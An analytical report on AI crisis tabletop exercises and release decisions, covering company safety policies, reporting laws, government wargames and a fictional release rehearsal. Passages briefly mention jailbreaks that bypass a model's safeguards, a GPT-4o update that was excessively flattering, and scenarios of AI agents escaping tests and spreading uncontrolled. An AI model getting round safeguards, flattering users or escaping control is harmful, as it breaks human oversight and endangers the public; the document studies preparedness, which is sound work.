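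Anthropic may have moved the promise to another document. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its public safety goals, and on 19 October 2026 it listed five with target dates: stronger internal security, automated investigation of attacks, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and two policy papers. None of these is an exercise, but the public version is redacted, and only full-time staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the complete one. Anthropic also published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with Californian law, which covers its response to safety incidents. Anthropic removed the promise from its main safety policy, but that doesn't show that it has stopped holding exercises.

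Meanwhile, the company has become much better at testing its safeguards. According to the roadmap, it built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with people who had competed for rewards by attacking the company's biological weapons safeguards. Across eight questions and three generations of safeguards, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 cases and equalled it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human competitions had taken weeks or months.

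Rehearsal becomes more important when companies find weaknesses faster. A company that takes two days instead of two months to find weaknesses will find more of them just before a launch, and each time somebody will have to decide whether the weakness is serious enough to delay the launch.

Anthropic could restore the promise without rewriting its policy again. When it describes a risk mitigation in one of its Risk Reports, it commits to either following that description or reporting noteworthy changes. If it described its exercises there, it would have to tell the public if it abandoned them.

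### What companies say they have practised

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked them about their emergency preparations. In July 2025, it published answers from xAI, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The companies could tick any of five measures, but OpenAI wrote its own answer, which is summarised in its column below.

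| Measure | Zhipu AI | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, and tested this in the past year | Yes | Yes | Had done it in a real case |
| Can quickly restrict a model's abilities worldwide, and tested this in the past year | Yes | Yes | Can do it; no test mentioned |
| Held at least one full live emergency drill in the past year | Not ticked | Not ticked | Not mentioned |
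| Has a formal emergency plan with a named commander and staff on duty at all hours | Yes | Not ticked | Has plans, response leads and on-call staff |
| Has 24-hour contacts with government agencies for specific risks | Yes | Not ticked | Not mentioned |

OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o worldwide after the update turned out to be too flattering and agreeable. This real case is better evidence than any drill that OpenAI can undo a release, at least while the model is on its own servers. It does not show that the company can recognise a bad release beforehand, since somebody had approved the update.

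By November 2025, Z.ai had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had held at least one full live drill in the previous 12 months. The company may have held the drill after the first survey, or another employee may have interpreted the question differently. The published answer does not give the scenario, the participants or the result.

Z.ai's answers warrant some caution. In July 2025 it also said it had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice. A year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that the company had no published framework. Perhaps Z.ai was counting a document that the institute does not consider a framework. The institute could settle such questions by asking every company that reports a drill for the date, the scenario, the attendees' job titles and one thing that changed afterwards. These details would reveal little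 to an attacker.

All five measures concern emergency response, so a company could meet them all even if its chief executive had never practised turning down a launch. The institute could add one question to its next survey: "In the past 12 months, have the people who approve releases rehearsed a case in which holding back a model was a serious option?"

Some companies would have to clarify their procedures before rehearsing them. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute said it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. It also found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. Staff may know more than the institute could find out, but if they do not, they should start with a workshop to agree on who decides and how.

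### Planning for the day after

Axios published the most recent news about such exercises on 9 October 2026. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe involving AI. The executives thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

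The executives were mainly concerned with politics. They expected the public to turn further against AI and its leaders, and assumed Democrats in Congress would move quickly to shut the technology down. Their planning included worst-case scenarios but focused mostly on educating members of Congress. They believed new regulation had no chance of passing at the time, and wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster.

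An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it did not treat these scenarios as inevitable. OpenAI therefore still rehearses in some form, despite giving drills a lower priority in 2025. The description fits a tabletop exercise, but the spokesperson did not say who takes part or whether any scenario ends in a launch decision. It is also unclear whether these exercises are the political planning that Axios described. Anthropic declined to comment to Axios.

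Planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe is reasonable, and companies in other dangerous industries do it too. But it assumes the catastrophe has already happened, so participants don't have to ask which earlier decision might have prevented it. An executive who believes a disaster is likely within a year should be at least as interested in the launches planned for that year as in planning for the aftermath.

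The executives could answer that their own launches may make little difference. Many capable models have public weights that anyone can download, and a company that holds back its own model has no control over those. That lowers the benefit of a hold but does not remove it. One scenario in the Axios report is a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal tests, and in that case the company's own decisions would matter a great deal.

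Companies could correct the imbalance with little extra effort by running the same scenario twice. In the morning, executives would deal with the aftermath of an attack that used their model. In the afternoon, the facilitator would take them back to the week before the model's release, give them only the evidence available then, and ask whether they would launch. It is especially important that the evidence sometimes favours release, because the morning session may bias executives against it.

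### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it explained that developers would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a safety incident.

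The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more detailed. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, a company that signs must report a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on its severity. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It has to explain the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, and keep the records for at least five years.

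A developer could meet all these reporting duties without holding an exercise. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers both the Californian law and the European code but contains no promise to hold exercises, so the company evidently does not think it has to publish one.

The deadlines are still a good reason to rehearse, because two days is not long to find out what a model did, who was harmed and which authorities need to know. American nuclear plants already practise for a 15-minute deadline. An AI company could give its response team a simulated incident on a Friday evening and see whether the team has an acceptable report by Sunday.

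Release decisions have no step that is as easy to time, and reporting duties of this kind begin only after an incident. In the July 2025 survey, OpenAI and xAI said they had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company if tests showed a model was too dangerous to deploy. SB 53 has narrowed this gap, because the state now receives summaries of risks from internal use. But a rehearsal that ends in a decision to hold the model should still cover whom to tell, especially if a competitor may soon release a similar one.

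SB 53 also exposes companies to fines if they break commitments in their published frameworks. A promise to hold a yearly exercise would therefore be more credible in Anthropic's compliance framework than in its voluntary policy. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic argued that legally requiring transparency practices would prevent companies from quietly abandoning them once competition intensified. Those practices did not include exercises, and a few months later Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer promised to hold them.

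But fines could also discourage new promises. A cautious lawyer would advise a company not to promise any exercise it might need to postpone, even if it intended to hold one. Legislators could avoid this problem by requiring the exercise itself, as the NRC does for nuclear plants.

### Exchanging planned responses

Mengesha, a researcher on AI policy, has proposed that developers tell each other in advance how they plan to respond to an emergency. A recent attack on South Korean financial companies shows why this could help. According to Curi, a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell the data. Anthropic could investigate and close an account, but it had no control over the other models. If the developers had shared their plans, they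 would at least have known whom to call and what information the others would need.

An exchange could also reveal that plans which look cautious on their own fail in combination. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But as the Future of Life Institute points out, each of these statements depends on other developers stopping at the same time, and no company has committed to going first. The companies also have not said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. If three companies each plan to hold back a dangerous model only when the other two do so, all three may release it.

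One obstacle is the need for secrecy, because a useful plan would show an attacker how quickly a company notices trouble and which safeguards it relies on. Anthropic already removes material from its public roadmap partly for this reason. Competition is probably a bigger obstacle. A company that admits it would hold back a model for three months tells its rivals how long they would have to overtake it. Companies may also worry that discussing with one another when to withhold products would break competition law. They would have no easy way to check one another's plans, so a company could promise a long hold just to encourage its rivals to do the same.

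Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute said it was unclear how the companies were carrying out or using the agreement, and it found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared such information with others in the industry. As described, the agreement covers what the companies find, and would need to be extended to cover how they plan to respond.

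A trusted intermediary would make that easier, because it could read every company's plan in confidence and tell the companies only where the plans conflict. It could also watch their rehearsals, which would show whether executives follow the plans when a launch is at stake. Anthropic may be moving towards something similar. In its roadmap, Anthropic says it has committed to embedding independent evaluators, with more access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually have. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support such access. These evaluators could attend a release rehearsal if the company let them.

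A government can address competition more directly by placing the same obligation on every developer. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes such obligations for China, where the authorities now recognise AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, comparable to epidemics and natural disasters. Current Chinese rules require assessments before deployment and reports of incidents, but emergency preparedness remains underdeveloped. The paper recommends that regulators require evaluations of catastrophic risk and oblige developers of the most advanced models to maintain frontier safety policies. It argues that these policies fit the prevention and monitoring phases of China's four-phase emergency system, so regulators could build on what already exists.

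This could work within China, although Chinese regulators could not impose the same duties on the American companies that Chinese developers compete with. It also might not lead to rehearsals. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their frontier safety policies while removing their promises of exercises, so a government that wants developers to rehearse should explicitly require exercises, including some that end in a decision about whether to release a model.

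## Exercises on AI crises and what they found

AI companies have published almost no results from their own exercises, including the "day after" planning that Curi reported in October 2026. Governments and research institutes have been more open. Some people in the industry supported joint exercises early on. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley held for AI companies, officials and academics. Participants listed tabletop exercises, along with crisis hotlines and incident sharing, among the ways to make AI less likely to cause conflict between states.

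Most of the published exercises put players in the role of a government after something has already gone wrong. None of the organisers describes a session about whether a company should release a particular model. But players kept wishing somebody had settled certain questions earlier, and the best time to settle many of them would have been before the release.

### How a "Day After" exercise works

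RAND, an American research organisation, has run the largest known series of AI crisis exercises. It adapted them from its "Day After" method, which it described in a 2003 book on defence decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), one of several reports with that title, gives the fullest account of the AI version. A session lasts two hours, requires no preparation and has 10 to 16 players. They usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who convenes the meeting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are much as they are today unless told otherwise.

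In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government wants to achieve, what it could do and what might follow, and the group agrees on advice for the president. In the second turn, the story moves forward and the crisis usually gets worse. The players hear another briefing and advise the president again, and the facilitator asks them to reassess their earlier advice. Some sessions add "backcasting", in which players consider what somebody could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

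A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND's analysts later compare notes from several sessions. They look for the judgements the players' decisions depended on, the abilities the players wished the government had, and the plans they thought somebody should have written. Nobody scores the players. RAND uses the method to find unknown problems and learn what the government lacks, more than to train or test the players.

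Smith and colleagues' exercises are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. The exercises start with a crisis because Smith and colleagues think AGI's effects are too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly through policies made in advance, so policy will probably develop in response to particular incidents. That may be a fair prediction about governments, but it fits developers less well, because a developer makes a decision in advance every time it releases a model.

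Backcasting comes closest to the release decision, but it is optional, and players do it after learning how the scenario ends. Someone who has just spent two hours on a cyberattack will easily see that the company should have held the model back, but its executives would have had only a test report and a launch date when they made the decision.

### Cabinet exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

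The most relevant exercises of 2026 took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe organised them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played cabinet ministers in a two-turn "Day After" exercise.

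The scenario involved FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had received public backing and money from the players' own government. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers had to decide whether this was a national crisis and what to do about the developer. In the second turn, a competitor published the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards. The government had some influence over FlowGPT's developer, but that was of little use against a model anyone could download.

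The players spent time debating what kind of situation they faced instead of responding to it. Cyberattacks happen every day, and nobody had agreed how many or how serious they had to be to count as a national crisis. The officials therefore wanted to set thresholds in advance. American nuclear plants have such thresholds, called emergency action levels. A threshold for cyberattacks would be harder to write, but even a rough one, such as "three hospitals have stopped admitting patients because of related attacks", would give ministers something to check.

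This finding is good evidence that the officials knew of no usable trigger, but weaker evidence about how much time a real cabinet would lose, because people spend most of a tabletop exercise debating and the published summary does not give the number of minutes. A functional exercise, with ministers in their own offices and attacks continuing while they talked, would give a better estimate of the lost time.

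The officials also had no independent way to find out how dangerous FlowGPT was. They had to rely on the developer's own risk assessment, which might have been biased, and on whatever else it chose to share. They wanted governments to build the technical capacity to evaluate models themselves, and thought governments could use public funding and purchasing to get more information from developers.

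The scenario may have produced some of this result, because players who receive no independent assessment will notice that they need one. The finding would be stronger if the organisers had let players call their real agencies to ask for one. One of the organisers also evaluates AI models as its main work, so it had an interest in the conclusion. However, players in RAND's American exercises asked for much the same thing in quite different crises.

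Public funding also made the decision harder. To act against FlowGPT's developer, which they had promoted, the ministers had to admit that their own oversight had failed and accept political and economic damage. Executives are in a similar position when evidence emerges against a model they have already approved. A government that funds a developer could reduce the problem by specifying in the contract which test results it will see before a release, and by having officials who did not choose the company review them.

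On other matters, the players disagreed or found gaps:

- **Allies.** They debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted countries or more widely, possibly including adversaries.
- **Exposure.** National agencies had no baseline assessment of which critical systems AI-enabled attacks could damage, so they could not decide what to protect first.
- **Public messages.** Players found specific, practical advice for the people most at risk more useful than a general warning or silence.
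- **International agreements.** Countries needed to act together because the models crossed borders, but negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

The second turn is probably the most instructive for release decisions. Any limits that ministers had negotiated with FlowGPT's developer lost much of their value once the rival model was available. A company that publishes a model's weights therefore weakens the restrictions that governments and other developers have placed on similar models. When a developer rehearses an open release, a participant could play a minister and ask which options the government would lose the next day.

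Shamir and colleagues combine the findings of the three sessions, so readers cannot tell whether the countries differed. A comparison would have been interesting because France is home to the AI developer Mistral, so its officials may find it easier than most to imagine having to act against a national champion.

### RAND's American series

According to RAND's Rich Girven, his team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, that works out to 13 or 14 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. Three of the scenarios bear on release decisions in different ways.

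RAND ran the exercise Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the scenario, somebody has attacked vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The players have to decide how to respond without knowing who did it. A week later in the story, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

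The players' preferred response depended on who was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could not pursue all these responses at once, so they also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

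They also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but doubted that the government could. It did not know which systems were vulnerable, and it would need help from the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad. Before releasing a model, a developer can ask large customers where they will run it, whether they can disconnect it, and what would still work without it. The developer can also keep records that would help investigators establish whether its model was involved in an attack.

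The players' backgrounds limit what the exercise shows about real governments. Smith and colleagues report that only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government principals or staff. The other 33 were analysts, 15 of them junior, and in one session nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND had reasons to want a mixture, since nobody is an expert on a rogue AI. But the results are better evidence of which questions an informed group would raise than of what a real Principals Committee would decide. The organisers also made small changes to the scenario as they went, so the four sessions were not identical.

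Two Moonshots comes much closer to a release decision. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six sessions in *Infinite Potential*. Players first learn that China will spend $200 billion trying to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has passed a performance threshold that represents AGI and asks for direct government support. No one has died, and the players have to decide what to do about a technical claim they cannot easily check.

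Many of them wanted to help AI companies. They often favoured investment and looser energy rules, and suggested giving developers access to sensitive or even classified data. A company that could receive such help has a motive to exaggerate what its model can do, whereas FlowGPT's developer had a motive to play this down. An independent test would help the government in both cases, most of all if it is done before the company has staked its reputation on the answer.

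Predd and colleagues also found that the players' recommendations depended on what they feared most. Those who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down Chinese AI. Those who emphasised the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. How much time players thought they had to act depended partly on how they defined AGI. A company's executives could likewise disagree over the same test report if they weigh the harm of a bad release against that of a needless hold differently. They should find this out before the real meeting.

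In Viral Uplift, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 players, including senior officials, analysts and specialists. The players debated whether the government would achieve more by restricting AI models or by focusing on the people who might misuse them, and whether AI was a "game changer" for biological threats or only made existing methods more effective. They thought better outbreak surveillance was the most important thing to build.

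This ranking makes sense for officials already facing a pandemic, and surveillance would also help against natural diseases. It does not show that restrictions on models matter less, because restricting a model is most useful before it has helped someone make a virus, while surveillance can detect an outbreak only after people are infected. The same players might have ranked the options differently if the scenario had started a week before the model's release.

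The players' priorities generally reflect their scenarios. In the biological scenario they wanted biological surveillance, and after an attack with no known culprit they wanted better ways to find the culprit. A priority that recurs in very different scenarios deserves more weight. Players in Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises all wanted governments to be able to assess AI systems quickly, although some thought this would require a partnership with the developers.

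### Intelligence Rising and the race between developers

Intelligence Rising gives more attention to the companies. Players represent governments, such as the United States and China, and AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, which compete to build increasingly powerful systems. They decide how fast to move, whom to work with and how much risk to accept. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experiences of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years.

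They found that races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of AI development.

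Some of these patterns are relevant to a company deciding whether to hold back a model. If players' agreements often weaken, a company that plans to wait only while its rivals wait should decide in advance what it will do when one of them stops waiting. Security matters because holding back a model achieves little if somebody steals the weights during the delay.

Facilitators' recollections are good evidence that something can happen in a game. Facilitators who have watched dozens of groups will also notice which rules confuse players and which strategies new players rarely consider. But recollections are poor evidence of how often something happens, because people remember a dramatic betrayal better than an agreement that held. They also cannot establish why it happened. Facilitators rule on players' moves, so their own ideas about AI races may shape the outcomes they later take as confirming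 those ideas.

More games would not solve this problem. If a pattern had appeared in all 43 games, its true frequency in games with similar rules, facilitators and players would be at least 93 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But actual companies might still behave differently. If the rules reward whichever team gets to powerful AI first, for example, the players will race even if actual companies would not.

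*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which, as its title indicates, players who fell behind took more risks. In each round, players choose between buttons marked "safe" and "unsafe". In one sample round, the player who chose "unsafe" advanced 1.5 steps and earned 2.4 points, while the one who chose "safe" advanced one step and earned 0.6. The race can end at random, so players cannot be sure how many rounds they have left to catch up.

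The researchers also asked players afterwards whether their opponent's choices had affected their own, so they could compare people's explanations with their recorded choices. A facilitator's memory of a game from three years earlier doesn't allow that comparison. However, the experiment is much simpler than a release decision. In a real company, the risky option is usually a launch that several sensible people have described as safe enough, rather than a button marked "unsafe".

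The experiment and the facilitators' accounts have different weaknesses, but both suggest that competition makes people less careful. A release rehearsal should therefore include some cases in which the company is clearly behind. A group that holds back a doubtful model while in the lead may behave differently when a rival's model has been out for two months.

### Shorter exercises and informal accounts

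In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. According to CISA, more than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Palantir, the FBI and the National Security Agency took part. The participants worked through an attack on a system that used AI and practised sharing information and coordinating their response.

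CISA did not disclose what the simulated incident was, but an official said the exercise had helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact at each other's organisations, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. This result is modest but useful, since the European players had trouble getting information from a developer. Few organisers have followed up an exercise as directly as CISA did. It used what it learned to draft a guide to handling such incidents, then tested the draft in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

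The following April, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a single session at a conference in Washington. Its paper *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes players in roles such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They first received ambiguous intelligence that an AI developer might have lost control of a system, then signs of foreign interference, and then a report that China might have built AGI. The players had to judge which reports to believe and agree on a proportionate response.

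The institute concluded that existing ways of managing crises may be too slow for AI. One attendee said more bluntly, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". The session is only weak evidence for these conclusions, because people at a conference may not know what plans the government has, and the institute did not compare the players' response with one that followed an existing plan. But the opening is a good model for anyone writing a release scenario, because the players had to act before they knew whether anything had happened. The institute does not mention anyone playing the developer's management, who would probably have known the most.

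The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, plays longer games, which can last more than six hours, to think through possible futures. Players take the parts of governments, AI developers, people working on AI safety and the AI itself, whose goals are drawn by lot and may not match what humans want. The group's scenario *AI 2027* drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Most of the public evidence on how these games play out is informal.

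In one version, the American government is unusually competent and worried about AI, leads an agreement to pause development, and the humans win easily. In another, the Chinese government has these qualities instead, and the AIs win easily. One session of each proves little, but the difference shows how much organisers can affect the outcome by changing one role description. A company that rehearses with a very cautious chief executive may learn only that it is safe while that person is in charge. One player also felt that the games limited creative strategies because the person running them had to rule quickly on everything. Millennium Challenge had a more serious form of this adjudication problem.

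### What the players decided, and what they did not

| Exercise | Sessions | What the organisers took from it | Nearest thing to a release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| European cabinet exercises | 3 | Issues and priorities from the discussions | Whether to act against a model already in use |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Key judgements, missing abilities and plans | Which systems to shut down |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Key judgements, including on technical claims | Whether to support a company that says it has AGI |
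| Viral Uplift | 10 | Key judgements, missing abilities and plans | Whether to restrict models |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Patterns that facilitators recalled | How fast to develop AI against rivals |
| CISA | 2 | Contacts and lessons for a guide | None disclosed |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 1 | Ideas for further research | How to act on an uncertain warning about a developer |
| AI Futures Project | About 25 before *AI 2027* | Material for a scenario | Whether to pause development |

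Governments have good reasons to practise making these decisions, which are theirs to make. A separate exercise could cover the earlier meeting where FlowGPT's developer decided to release the model.

Developers can also use the European findings to check their preparations. Before a launch, the group could spend ten minutes, with no disaster scenario, on the questions a minister would ask on the first day of a crisis: how to recognise attacks that use the model, what the tests showed, and who can restrict its use. If nobody can answer, the company has found a problem with its release plan.

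### Whether anyone measured readiness

None of the published accounts reports a test of the players' readiness before and after an exercise. RAND says that its games help people make better decisions in a crisis and "advance readiness", but gives no figures. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to places where they believe their game taught players about the complexities of AI governance, but this is an informed opinion, not a measurement. Most of these exercises had another purpose, so the lack of a test doesn't make them failures, but without one a government cannot cite them as evidence that its officials are more ready.

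Surveying people before and after an event is not difficult. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this with 89 people at Harvard, although the event was not an exercise. Their average estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and the share who strongly agreed that the issue should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. These answers show a change in opinion, but people can become more worried about AI without learning whom to call in a crisis. If a crisis exercise had the same effect on executives, they might hold back more models, including safe ones.

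A better test would give every player the same one-page case. Half of them, chosen at random, would answer before the session and the other half afterwards. They might have to say whether the situation counts as a crisis, who has the authority to act, and what they would ask the developer for first. Someone who does not know when each person answered would mark the answers. Because nobody sees the case twice, the second group cannot do better just by remembering it.

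With 50 officials, about the number in the European exercises, this test would have a good chance of detecting an improvement only if it were large, around 0.8 standard deviations. With the 119 players of Viral Uplift, it could detect an improvement of about half a standard deviation. These figures are slightly optimistic, because people in the same session learn from one another, so their results are not fully independent. But RAND has run hundreds of simulations, and a few extra minutes of work in each could have produced more evidence on readiness than all the AI exercises published so far. RAND could also send the players another case six months later to find out whether the benefit lasts.

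## An AI release rehearsal worked through

Anthropic made two decisions in 2026 that are good examples to base a rehearsal on. In April, it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. In June, it released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, to the general public with safeguards.

### The Mythos Preview and Fable 5 releases

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes how the first decision came about. Early signs in training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help.

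Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced a restricted release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software.

Anthropic's safety policy did not require this restriction, so a committee that only checked the model against the policy could have approved a general release. The company also admitted that it had discovered oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do, which gave its leaders some reason to distrust their own evidence.

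Outside evidence mostly supports their caution. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about 15 benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months.

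Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program. Epoch AI still concluded that wide access would probably have forced defenders to patch their software much faster. It also found that some sceptics had relied on tests of an early version much weaker than the one the partners received, a mistake that a release committee could easily make too.

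Before the June release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general access. By 9 June it believed its own safeguards were strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered this kind of model too disruptive to release widely.

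Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking or biology and pass them to an older model. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. But Anthropic disclosed that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 judged that the underlying model had not crossed the threshold for helping create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

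At 5:21 p.m., three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the new model. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, officials issued the order reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says many weaker models could find the same flaws. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, a security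 executive Anthropic had shared the Amazon report with, thought the government had overreacted. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

The episode shows that executives may have very little time to answer a serious allegation, and may strongly disagree with officials about what the same evidence means. It does not establish that releasing Fable 5 was a mistake.

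### The company, the people and the evidence packet

The rehearsal below is an illustration. The AI developer Larkfield, its model Plover, its policy and all the results are fictional.

Larkfield plans to release Plover to the public at nine tomorrow morning. Under Larkfield's safety policy, a model crosses the capability threshold for hacking if it completes a full attack on a simulated company network in more than 20 per cent of attempts. Larkfield may give a model above the threshold only to approved security organisations until two outside teams have each spent 100 hours trying to break its safeguards and failed.

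Seven people play their own roles: the chief executive, the heads of safety, evaluations, product and security, the general counsel, and a junior evaluator who helped run the tests. A board member is on call by phone. The facilitator, two observers and an adjudicator come from outside the company, and a stand-in acts as a government official.

The participants receive five documents:

- a 40-page test report, in which Plover completed the attack in 6 of 40 attempts, or 15 per cent
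- a safeguards report, which describes 600 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak, and partial progress towards one by a public institute in two days
- a memo on the launch, including what a delay would cost
- the safety policy in full
- the draft announcement

The test report contains two problems that participants have to find for themselves. The first is on page 27, where the testers mention that they used a version of Plover from two weeks earlier. This is realistic, since Anthropic also ran its longest biological tests of Mythos Preview on an earlier version, although it checked that the two versions had comparable abilities. The second problem is that the testers made only 40 attempts. Six succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 30 per cent, so even the older version could have been over the threshold.

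Only the adjudicator has the record of the story's facts. The release version would succeed in 11 of 40 attempts if the testers repeated the full test. The jailbreak that worries the government unlocks nothing that older models cannot do. The first warning is therefore serious and the second is minor, so a group that treats them the same way will get one of them wrong.

### The timetable and the five injects

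| Time | What happens | Options open to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | Everyone reads the packet alone | None yet |
| 13:45 | First discussion, with the most junior person speaking first | Release, restrict or hold |
| 14:10 | The head of evaluations receives a late test result | Also a delay until Monday for a full repeat |
| 14:40 | A rival launches a similar model | The same, but an argument based on the rival needs the board's approval |
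| 15:10 | The junior evaluator refuses to sign the test report | Answer her and go ahead, run the test she wants, or restrict |
| 15:40 | Engineers offer wider safeguards by morning | Also a release with more requests going to an older model |
| 16:05 | A government official asks for a postponement | Agree, refuse, or ask for the evidence first |
| 16:20 | Each person writes down a probability of serious harm and how much worse it would be than a needless hold, then votes | All of the above |
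| 16:30 | The chief executive decides, and the group completes the record | |
| 16:45 | Debrief until 17:30 | |

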